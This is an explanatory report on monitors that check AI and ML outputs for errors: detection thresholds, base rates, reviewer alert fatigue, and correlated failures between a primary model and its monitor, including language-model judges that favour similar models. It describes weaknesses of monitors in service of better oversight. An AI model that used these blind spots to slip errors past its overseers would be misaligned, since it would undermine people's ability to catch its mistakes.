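| Damage | Model wrong | Unfamiliar-data monitor: errors caught | Unfamiliar-data monitor: correct answers rejected | Likely-error monitor: errors caught | Likely-error monitor: correct answers rejected |
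|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% | 16% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Random noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |

The unfamiliar-data monitor caught every error under random noise by rejecting every picture. In fog, it rejected a slightly larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. It detected the fog, but its rejections didn't show which foggy pictures the model could handle. Dario and colleagues consider such caution acceptable because badly damaged pictures should be rare in practice, but they might not be rare at an airport with frequent fog.

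Frosted blur nearly doubled the model's error rate but hardly affected the four properties that the unfamiliar-data monitor measures. The two monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

The likely-error monitor, which had done best on undamaged pictures, did worse than chance on pictures with random noise. It rejected 37% of correct answers and only 6% of wrong ones. Noise that disrupts the primary model also disrupts the internal numbers this monitor depends on. The study therefore recommends running the unfamiliar-data monitor first and using the likely-error monitor only on the remaining pictures.

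*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes identifying the internal features that the last step of a landing model's calculation relies on, and checking only those. If they are absent for a new picture, the system discards the answer, even when the picture looks ordinary and the answer comes with high confidence. Checking only those features makes sense because internal numbers can change without affecting the output, as the experiments with altered chest X-ray classifiers showed.

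### Learning from the primary model's own errors

If the goal is to catch errors, a monitor can learn from them directly, and a second Stanford project partly does this. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* previews a December 2025 conference talk about a monitor for another commercial head-scan detector. The monitor compares each scan with past scans that the detector correctly cleared, and treats a scan far from all of them as suspicious. "Normal" therefore means scans that the detector is known to handle well, not just common scans.

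The detector alone found 361 of 567 bleeds, or 64%. Adding the monitor raised this to 75%, and to 81% with a stricter threshold, which recovered almost half of the 206 bleeds the detector had missed. Carey mentions "moderate rises in false positives" but gives no number, so it is impossible to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

An error predictor learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) built one for language models that answer a broad multiple-choice exam. Each training example contained a question, the primary model's name, its full written answer and a label marking the answer right or wrong. The predictor needs only text, so a company can use it even without access to the primary model's internals.

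The team trained small language models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and compared them with a model four times that size, Qwen3-32B. The larger model received no training for the task and was asked to state, as a percentage, how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

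| Monitor | Checking Llama 3.1 8B | Checking Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no training | 0.833 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar past cases with their marks | 0.862 | 0.796 |
| Small model trained on that primary model's past answers | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Small model trained on past answers from eight primary models | 0.890 | 0.865 |

Past answers helped in every form. Showing the larger model just five marked examples made it perform about as well as the small model trained on one primary model's record. Training one predictor on eight models' records worked best, even though the total amount of training was the same as for eight separate predictors. Many of the same questions are evidently hard for different language models.

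Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. Gemma 3 27B answers 78.8% of the exam questions correctly, so a monitor that approved every answer would be right 78.8% of the time without catching any errors. The untrained Qwen3-32B scored 80.7% and the best predictor 83.6%, so the gap between them looks small.

The predictor worked well on new primary models but less well on a different set of questions. It still ranked the new answers usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate until the team adjusted them using graded answers from 5% of the new set. A hospital that trains an error predictor on emergency scans should expect a similar result when it uses the predictor on outpatient scans.

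Xiao and colleagues also found no advantage for a model in judging its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at judging Llama's answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A company therefore has little reason to use its primary model as the monitor, and some reason to use a stronger language model.

### Giving a language model a written description

A monitor that follows a written policy needs no labelled examples, so it can work from the first day. A hospital that uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions might instruct the monitor to flag any reply that names a dose without telling the patient to confirm it with a pharmacist, or that advises someone with chest pain to wait until morning. Developers use the same design to monitor AI agents as they work.

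The staff can change the instruction in minutes, and the monitor can produce a written reason for each flag that a reviewer can check. It can also detect new kinds of dangerous reply, as long as the description covers them. But if the description mentions doses and not drug interactions, the monitor may approve a fatal combination of drugs.

The untrained Qwen3-32B in the exam study gives a rough idea of how such a monitor might perform, since it also worked from an instruction alone. But it was told to judge whether an answer was right, which requires knowing the subject. Checking whether a reply names a dose is much easier, and judging whether advice is reckless is perhaps harder. The hospital would need to test its own instruction on a few hundred replies that clinicians have already judged, including enough unacceptable ones to measure how often the monitor catches them.

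Vague instructions make the results less consistent. "Flag unsafe advice" doesn't define "unsafe", so the language model's classifications may change after the provider updates it. Examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies should help with borderline cases, much as five marked answers improved Qwen3-32B's judgments.

### Choosing a design

The choice of monitor usually depends on the available labels. A hospital with no confirmed diagnoses can build a novelty monitor for scans or write a policy for text. If it has several thousand scans with diagnoses, it can train a disagreement monitor, and it may be able to extract some diagnoses from old radiology reports. An error predictor needs the primary model's answers on labelled cases and, most importantly, enough wrong answers to learn from. If the primary model errs on 5% of scans, 10,000 answers checked against labels contain only about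 500 errors.

A new primary model has no such record. The hospital could create one by running the detector over its labelled archive. Alternatively, it could start with a disagreement monitor and save the radiologists' verdict on each flag until there are enough to train an error predictor. With this second approach, it must also review a random sample of unflagged scans. Otherwise the record will contain no findings that both models missed, and the new monitor can't learn to recognise them.

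Most of these monitors work from inputs and final answers, so only checks on internal numbers, such as the likely-error monitor for runways, require the vendor's cooperation. Limited access is less of a problem than the vendor replacing the primary model without notice. A novelty monitor that uses only inputs will keep working as before, but the inputs it treats as ordinary may not match the new model's training data. An error predictor may keep predicting mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

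The choice depends partly on time. Staff can write a policy or set image-quality rules within days, but collecting labels for a disagreement monitor or an error predictor may take months. Each check also takes time to run. During an aircraft landing, the result is needed almost immediately, which favours fixed rules and simple measurements. A radiology department can usually wait while five networks process a scan, if it has the hardware.

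Before adopting any of them, the staff should test the monitor on cases that the primary model got wrong and compare it with random flagging at the same rate. In the runway study, the monitor for unfamiliar data rejected 19% of the undamaged pictures and caught 20% of the errors, so random flagging would have done almost as well.

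## Setting the threshold and deciding what a flag triggers

Most monitors give each output a score, such as the estimated probability that it is wrong, and flag the output if its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct outputs. Whether the flags are worth reviewing depends heavily on how common errors are.

### Why rare errors make flags hard to use

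Suppose a primary model produces 100,000 outputs a day, and 500 of them are wrong. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag 400 of the errors and 1,990 of the 99,500 correct outputs. Staff would get 2,390 flags, and about 17% of them would point to a real error.

Now suppose the model improves and only 50 outputs a day are wrong. The same monitor flags 40 errors and 1,999 correct outputs, so the share of real errors falls to about 2%. Staff used to read six flags to find one error, and now they read 51. The general formula is

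share of flags that are errors = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate limits systems that look for attacks on computer networks. It limits the invented monitor too. With 500 errors a day, raising the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 100% increases the share of flags that are real errors only from 17% to 20%, while halving its false-alarm rate instead increases the share to 29%. False alarms are still a problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. False alarms also made the Stanford ensemble's flags on "no bleeding" answers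 less useful as bleeding became rarer.

The next table shows the invented monitor at different thresholds, with 500 errors a day. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Errors missed | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42% | 210 | 100 | 290 | 68% |
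| 0.5% | 63% | 315 | 498 | 185 | 39% |
| 1% | 72% | 360 | 995 | 140 | 27% |
| 2% | 80% | 400 | 1,990 | 100 | 17% |
| 5% | 89% | 445 | 4,975 | 55 | 8% |
| 10% | 95% | 475 | 9,950 | 25 | 5% |

### Starting from the number of flags people can read

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for one security analyst. At that rate, 2,390 flags take 199 hours to read, which is one eight-hour shift for about 25 people, and a team of four can read 384 in one shift.

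To set its threshold, the team can run the monitor on a few weeks of past outputs and find the score that about 384 outputs exceed on a typical day. It should then set the threshold slightly above that score to leave room for busy days. This puts the team near the top row of the table, where 290 errors a day pass without a flag. If that is too many, changing the threshold won't help, and the team needs more reviewers or a better monitor.

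Another option is to read the 384 highest-scoring outputs every day, whatever their scores. This keeps the workload constant, but the number of flags won't rise even on a day when errors triple. With a fixed threshold, the number would jump, which is a useful warning. A team that prefers a constant workload can get the same warning by also counting how many outputs exceed a fixed score.

### Starting from the cost of a miss and a false alarm

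If a team can put a price on each kind of mistake, it can compare thresholds directly. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, uses this formula for the expected cost per output:

cost = base rate × (1 − detection rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

In Munigety's scenario, a system drafts replies to customers and addresses 2% of them to the wrong person. The assumed costs are $50 for an error that reaches a customer and $0.42 for a needless review, which takes a senior agent about 30 seconds. Without a monitor, the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts cost $1,000. The best monitor caught 99% of errors with almost no false alarms, which reduced the cost to $8.96.

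Few real monitors will do this well, because the test used GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, on a simple sentence-completion task. The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewing correct flags. There were about 20 of them, and at $0.42 each they would add about $8, nearly doubling the total cost.

The table below applies Munigety's prices to the invented monitor, again with 500 errors in 100,000 outputs. Without any monitor, the errors would cost $25,000.

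| False-alarm rate | Misses at $50 | False alarms at $0.42 | Total | Total if a miss costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $14,500 | $42 | $14,542 | $1,492 |
| 0.5% | $9,250 | $209 | $9,459 | $1,134 |
| 1% | $7,000 | $418 | $7,418 | $1,118 |
| 2% | $5,000 | $836 | $5,836 | $1,336 |
| 5% | $2,750 | $2,090 | $4,840 | $2,365 |
| 10% | $1,250 | $4,179 | $5,429 | $4,304 |

If a miss costs $50, the cheapest of these thresholds is the one with a 5% false-alarm rate. Going from 2% to 5% catches 45 more errors and adds 2,985 false alarms, or 66 per extra error caught. That saves money because a miss costs as much as 119 false alarms. Going from 5% to 10% would lose money because it adds 166 false alarms per extra error caught.

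If a miss cost $5, the 1% row would be the cheapest. It would also be the cheapest if a miss still cost $50 but errors were ten times rarer, so a team whose model improves should probably raise its threshold.

The answer depends on how long a review takes. At five minutes, as the rate of 12 an hour implies, a false alarm costs about $4.17 and the cheapest row is again 1%, not 5%. The formula also assumes that somebody reads every flag. A team that can read only 384 flags a day gains nothing from a threshold that produces 5,420.

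Reviewers must also correct the errors they are shown. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food-aid payments in which an AI flags suspect cases. With AI-only review, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors among the flags, and 21 did when reviewers corrected all of them. The number also rose to 21 when reviewers still corrected 60% but the AI found every detectable error.

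### When the threshold moves by itself

A language model that answers only "accept" or "reject" shows no score, but it still has an implicit threshold for rejecting an output, and that threshold can shift even when nobody changes a setting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five language models 19 tasks in which an assistant had recommended a restaurant. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one of the user's conditions, and the evidence always included a customer review that exposed the problem. The team varied the assistant's description of its own work, from none at all to a long account that claimed to have verified the broken condition.

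Across 4,551 judgments, the monitors' detection rate stayed at 99% to 100%, even when the accounts were long. But when the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they were about, the false alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The worst model's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced false alarms for every model, although for three of the five they still rose as the accounts became longer.

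Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are wrong, the slightly better detection is worthwhile only when a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is an unusually high error rate. If 0.5% were wrong, as in the invented example, the same change would catch 7 more errors in 100,000 outputs and add about 20,900 false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 3,000 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify it.

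Asking the monitor how confident it is may not help. The worst model's average stated confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. The paper recommends the more practical precaution of tracking false alarms on work known to be good. Staff can give the monitor the same few hundred correct outputs every week and count how many it rejects.

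### Combining two checks

Suppose a second check also has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the two checks err independently. If staff flag an output when either check fires, they miss only the errors that both checks miss, which are 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all errors. The detection rate rises to 96% and the false-alarm rate to almost 4%. If they require both checks to fire, the detection rate falls to 64% and the false-alarm rate to 0.04%.

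The increase in detection rate from 80% to 96% exaggerates what the second check adds, because adding it also raised the total false-alarm rate to 4%. If the team had instead lowered the first check's threshold until it produced 4% false alarms, that check alone would have had a detection rate of about 87%. At the same false-alarm rate, the second check therefore adds about 9 percentage points.

This matters most when the two checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the second check catches only 30 of the 100 errors that the first one misses. The pair then catches 86% of errors, up from 80% for the first check alone, but lowering the first check's threshold would do slightly better without the expense of a second model.

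Munigety tested both rules by combining a monitor on the language model's internal numbers with a simple sentence parser. On clean test sentences, requiring both to fire removed every false alarm and missed no errors. When Munigety assumed that the parser would fail on 5% of real messages, requiring both could catch at most 94% of errors, and the internal monitor alone was cheaper. Flagging when either fired was cheapest when 20% of outputs were wrong.

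Munigety also concludes that requiring both checks to fire is best when misses are much worse than false alarms. This seems backwards. In the paper's own formula, as the penalty for a miss grows, the best rule is the one with the highest detection rate, and requiring both checks to fire can never catch more than accepting a flag from either one.

Requiring both checks to flag an output suits a team that wants to save computing or staff time. A quick check can examine every output, and a slower, more precise one can examine only those the first has flagged. Errors that the quick check misses go undetected, so it needs a low threshold for flagging.

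### What a flag triggers

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag and release the output | Errors are cheap or reversible, or the monitor is new and its false-alarm rate unknown | Nobody reads the log |
| Send the output to a person | A person can judge the case in the time available | Reviewers fall behind or approve by habit |
| Withhold the output | A wrong answer does more harm than a late one | Correct answers arrive late or never |
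| Fall back to a simpler method | An older model, a fixed rule or a manual procedure can do the job tolerably well | Staff are out of practice with it |
| Stop the system | Errors are spreading or could injure someone | A false alarm halts useful work |

In the invented example, withholding every flagged output would block five correct answers for each wrong one. At the strictest threshold in the table, about two-thirds of the flagged outputs are wrong, so withholding them is much easier to defend. A team can therefore set several thresholds on one score, logging outputs above the lowest, sending those above the next to a person, and withholding only those above the highest. Stopping the whole system usually calls for evidence from a series of outputs, unless one wrong output could be disastrous.

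The right response to a flag also depends on what would happen without the model. If a radiologist is going to read a head scan anyway, withholding a doubtful "no bleeding" answer does little harm. If the detector's output determines which scans the radiologist reads first, a scan whose answer is withheld has to move up the queue, or the patient may wait longer because of the flag.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. It includes advice on fallback for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and power plants. The agencies also advise operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.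 In the document's fictional example, an AI system predicts generator failures. One requirement is that its false alarms are rare, come with context and leave the operator something to act on.

Under the guidance, operators should also define a known good state and safe operating bounds to help them notice when a model drifts. One of its examples is a record check in which an algorithm looks for outliers in the downtime that a maintenance model predicts. Operators should decide in advance at what level of performance or safety the plant goes back to a system without AI. They also need a mechanism for returning to ordinary automation or manual control, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA and its partners add that staff may lose the skills needed for manual control, and recommend training to preserve them.

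The guidance is not binding, and it gives no figures for an acceptable false-alarm rate or a fallback threshold. That is understandable, since it covers everything from water treatment to traffic lights, but each operator has to work out its own figures.

### Late responses and silent monitors

A flag prevents harm only if the response comes in time. At 100,000 outputs a day, the hypothetical model releases about 8,300 in two hours. If its error rate has jumped to 5% and a flag takes two hours to reach someone with the authority to act, roughly 400 of those outputs will be wrong. The team therefore needs a rule for what the system does until that person responds. CISA and its partners urge particular caution where AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before the operator notices.

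It is sometimes worth waiting briefly before raising a flag. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms from devices that measure blood oxygen and pulse in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, and the study considers most of these short alarms unwarranted. A 30-second wait would have silenced them, but it would also have delayed every longer alarm by 30 seconds. A check on a stream of outputs can similarly require two unusual periods in a row before raising a flag. This does not work for a single output, because there is no second period to wait for.

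A monitor that has crashed raises no flags, so its failure can be mistaken for a day without problems. To detect this, staff can send the monitor a few outputs known to be wrong every hour and check that it flags them. They also need to decide what happens to outputs the monitor fails to judge. In the restaurant experiment, 9 of 4,560 answers were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues could leave them out of the analysis. At the same rate, a live system with 100,000 outputs a day would have about 200 without a verdict, which staff would have to release or withhold. For most dangerous uses, withholding them is safer, provided that a fallback is ready, because a monitor crash then stops the service instead of leaving it to run unchecked.

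### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

People respond more slowly when alarms are frequent, though the effect depends on the kind of alarm. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 patient-monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. On average, one sounded every 30 seconds at the urban and academic hospitals and every two minutes at the rural one. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds, but they took almost 15 minutes or longer to confirm a quarter of the low-severity alarms.

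The median time to confirm a low-severity alarm rose by one second for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour. For high-severity alarms, it took 128 extra alarms an hour to add one second. Staff seem to have prioritised urgent alarms over the rest, which is a good argument for grading flags by severity. The study measured the time to confirm an alarm, not how well staff dealt with it, so it can't show whether patients received worse care.

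Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may have seen the same alert so often that they stop noticing it. Fewer flags would help with the first problem, and suppressing repeats would help with the second. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit, and by 10% when the share of repeated alerts rose by 5%.

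Of all reviewers, security analysts do the work most like reading a monitor's flags. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, compared two groups who judged simulated alerts. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes the software, each of the 51 participants saw 50 alerts. Half of the alerts were false for 25 people, and 43 of the 50 were false for the other 26. The second group's share of false alerts, 86%, is close to the 83% of flags that are false in the invented example.

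The experiment measured how many true alarms each person recognised, how long they took, and their precision, which is the share of alerts they called real that actually were. Precision falls when true alarms are rarer, even if the reviewer is equally skilled. Someone who recognises 80% of true alarms and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, are less concerned about false alarms and suggest, based partly on personal experience, that analysts become comfortable with them and learn from them what normal activity looks like.

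Some flags that reviewers call false alarms have correctly detected behaviour that is unusual but legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners and found that most supposed false positives were of this kind. Reviewers of a model's outputs could record these cases separately from flags with no apparent cause. Unusual but legitimate behaviour may call for an update to the historical record, while flags with no apparent cause may call for a change to the monitor.

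A strict threshold can also leave reviewers with harder cases. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, some of which commercial face-recognition software had wrongly matched. Volunteers accepted 8.5% of the wrong matches that only a lenient setting would let through, and 21% of those that would also pass a much stricter one. The stricter setting would still let far fewer errors past reviewers, because it produces about a hundred times fewer wrong matches. But an organisation that tested its reviewers on the easier cases would overestimate how many of the remaining errors they catch.

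Even a reviewer who spots an error may leave the result unchanged. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, close to the 17% they revised when the AI was right. If a hospital sends flagged scans to a radiologist, it should ask the radiologist to record a decision to keep or change the model's answer, so that any doubts are acted on.

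## Why the monitor and the primary model miss the same errors

Reviewers can correct only the errors that a check flags, so a team also needs to estimate how many the check will miss. Multiplying the two models' failure rates gives too low an estimate if the models tend to miss the same errors. For example, if the head-scan detector and a second model are each wrong on 4% of scans, multiplying gives 0.16%, or 16 scans in 10,000.

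Multiplying the two models' error rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the second model does as well on the scans the first got wrong as it does on the rest. The Stanford ensemble fell far short of this. All five of its networks repeated the detector's mistake on 138 of the detector's 592 errors. Even if each network had been wrong on a third of all scans, independent failures would have produced only two or three such cases.

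### Hard cases are enough to break the multiplication

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such versions would fail together.

Let d(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x, if someone draws the version at random from all those that programmers might write. Now draw two versions separately. For any one input, the first draw has no influence on the second, so both versions fail with probability d(x) × d(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

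probability that both fail = mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

The first term is the joint failure rate you get by multiplying the versions' individual failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero if practically every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Keeping the teams apart makes the versions independent draws, but on average they will still fail together more often than the multiplication predicts if some inputs are harder than others.

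Suppose 95% of head scans are easy, and a model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The other 5% are hard, and the chance is 60%. Then

overall failure rate = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 3.95%

joint failures by multiplication = 0.0395² = 0.16%

actual joint failures = 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.60² = 1.81%

The two models fail together nearly twelve times as often as multiplying their error rates would predict, and over 99% of these joint failures are on hard scans. In 10,000 scans, the first model makes 395 errors. Multiplying the rates predicts that the second model will repeat 16 of them, but it repeats 181. Because the only possible answers are "bleed" and "no bleed", two wrong answers always match, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The second model therefore catches 54% of the first model's errors instead of the predicted 96%.

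Eckhardt and Lee also ask whether adding models always helps, and in this example it doesn't. A majority vote among three models is wrong on 3.27% of scans, slightly better than the 3.95% for a single model. If the models failed independently, the rate would be 0.46%. With more than three models, the vote's error rate rises again, because most models are usually wrong on a hard scan. The rate approaches 5% as the number of models grows, so a vote among very many models would do worse than a single model.

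The formula gives an average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. Anyone using the formula would also have to estimate the variance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual because its quantities are so difficult to estimate.

### When the two models find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), where teams can use different methods. An input then has one difficulty for the first method, dA, and another for the second, dB:

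probability that both fail = (mean of dA) × (mean of dB) + covariance of dA and dB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. The same formula works for a primary model and a monitor of any design, with dB as the chance that the monitor fails to flag an error on a given input.

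In the next table, both models have an overall failure rate of 3.95%, and 5% of scans are hard for each. Only the number of scans that are hard for both varies.

| Share of the first model's hard scans that are also hard for the second | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.81% | 46% |
| One in five | 0.42% | 11% |
| One in twenty (same as multiplying) | 0.16% | 4% |
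| None | 0.07% | 2% |

Even if the two models share only one-fifth of their hard scans, they fail together almost three times as often as you would expect from multiplying their error rates.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The formulas show that failures can coincide, but not how often they do in practice. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar echoes to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss their work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

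Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%.

Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. At least three programs failed together on 704 cases, when the expected number under independence was less than one, and eight programs failed together on two cases.

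Some pairs shared far more failures than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one of the California programs failed on all of them, although chance would have produced fewer than one shared failure. Another pair, also from different universities, shared 15 failures where chance would have produced 11. A team that had picked the second pair might have concluded that multiplying two programs' failure rates predicts how often they fail together.

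The students made similar mistakes without copying from one another. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle at the chosen point either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases, including all 37 cases where it made another program fail. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest.

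### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the students in the experiment had followed no proper development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that a problem specified in six pages left little room for variety. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six programming languages. The teams had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

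In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected that counting identical faults doesn't measure coincident failures, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. Many coincident failures in their experiment came from faults that seemed unrelated. The UCLA team had not published the figures needed for a direct comparison.

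The reply defends one side of a bitter quarrel, but it cites good independent support. NASA led a later experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, that used 20 programs from four universities, and one of the critics took part. According to the reply, the experiment's results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because all these experiments used small programs written by students, and nobody knows how far the tenfold figure applies elsewhere.

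By Knight and Leveson's figures, a group of three programs failed on average about 17 times less often than a single one. That is a worthwhile gain, but if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed several hundred times less often. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) found clear evidence across the field that separate versions bring some improvement, but no agreement on how much.

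Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for equipment that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent, because joint failures would be too rare to count. This is less of a problem for a head-scan detector, which makes enough errors for a hospital to see how many of them its monitor repeats.

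### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The students wrote their programs from scratch, whereas companies train their language models on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two such models give the same answer when both are wrong.

Two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions show how often models make the same mistakes. One, from Stanford's HELM project, contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The other collection, from the company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. In that collection, two models that were both wrong chose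 the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

A monitor that flags disagreements misses an error only when both models give the same wrong answer, so its catch rate depends on how often the models agree when both are wrong. Suppose a primary model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and the monitor gets 80 of those 200 wrong too. If the wrong answers were random, the two would match on about 27 of the 80, and the monitor would catch 87% of the primary model's errors. If they matched on 60% of the 80, or 48 questions, the monitor would catch 76%.

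Some pairs of models hardly differed in their wrong answers. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, both from Meta, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because Meta built the first on a text-only model closely related to the second. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them. A customer who bought one to check the other would have had practically the same model for this purpose, despite using two suppliers.

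Pairs of models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared a basic architecture, or were both accurate. Accuracy had the largest effect on the HELM questions, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the accuracy effect was about 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared company and 8 for a shared architecture. Choosing a monitor from a different company may therefore help less than hoped, particularly when both models are very accurate.

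### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at what this similarity does to a monitor that marks another model's answers. They first needed a measure that doesn't simply reward accuracy, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. They started from an existing one:

error consistency = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

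Here the overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and fail independently, the overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the models share half of their errors, the overlap is 90%, and the error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for whether the wrong answers match and how much probability each model gives to every option. Zero still means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

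Goel and colleagues then had nine language models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly because some of those models were more accurate, but the preference remained after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

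Kim and colleagues found the same kind of leniency and explain that a judge marks an error as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Excluding a model from judging its own work is therefore not enough to prevent this leniency.

Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes have become more similar as their capabilities have grown. This is a problem for monitoring because people rely more on an automated monitor when they can no longer find the errors themselves. The models in both studies are well out of date, so neither result shows how similar today's best models are.

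### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

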